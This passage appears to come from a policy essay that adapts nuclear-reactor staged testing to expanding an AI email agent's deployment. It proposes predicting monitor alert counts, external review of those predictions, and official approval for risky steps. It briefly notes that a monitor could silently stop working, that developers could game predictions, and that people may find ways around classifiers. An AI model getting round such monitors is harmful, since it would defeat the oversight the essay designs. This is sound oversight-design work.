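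Lowering a reactor's power doesn't undo everything either. Its fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, so the operator has to test the cooling systems in advance. The equivalent for the email agent would be a procedure for recalling messages and reversing payments, tested before the expansion begins.

### Predicting the next step

The most useful practice to copy is predicting the results of each step beforehand and stopping when the prediction is wrong. This works even without an agreed safe limit, because it tests whether the developer understands its own system.

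Suppose long experience shows that the email agent sets off about 40 serious alerts per million sessions. The next stage will bring a million sessions, so the developer predicts 40 alerts. If the alerts are independent, chance alone should keep the number between about 28 and 53 in 95% of cases. (Alerts that come in clusters would need a wider range.)

The developer should hold and investigate if it sees 75 alerts, or if it sees only five. A count of five may mean that the agent has improved, but it may also mean that the monitor has stopped working or that the new users are hardly using the agent's tools. A criterion of "fewer than 100 alerts" would have let the expansion continue in both cases. The model advancement rule has a similar weakness, since it sets an upper limit but no lower one.

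A developer could game this by predicting a range as wide as 0 to 500 alerts, so an outside reviewer should see the range and the reasoning behind it before the stage begins, as the NRC saw Grand Gulf's predicted stresses. The developer should also use its honest best estimate, for the same reason that reactor engineers do.

Predictions work best for frequent events caused by ordinary use. A developer can estimate how often its classifier will block a request, but not when somebody will find a way around the classifier. Correctly predicting 40 routine alerts therefore can't replace having outside testers attack the safeguards.

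AI regulators could combine the American and Canadian approaches to approvals. The developer could approve small steps itself if the results matched its predictions and an outside body received the data. A named official outside the company would have to approve the few steps that change the risk most, such as first public access, new tools that can spend money, weaker safeguards or publication of the weights.

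The reviewer could also allow larger steps for a developer with a good record. Under the NRC's guide, later plants can sometimes skip tests that the first plant of a new design has already passed. Similarly, if a developer predicts the alerts correctly through five expansions, the reviewer could let the developer triple the number of users next time instead of doubling it. A new model would have to start again with small steps, since it is more like a new reactor design than another copy of an old one.
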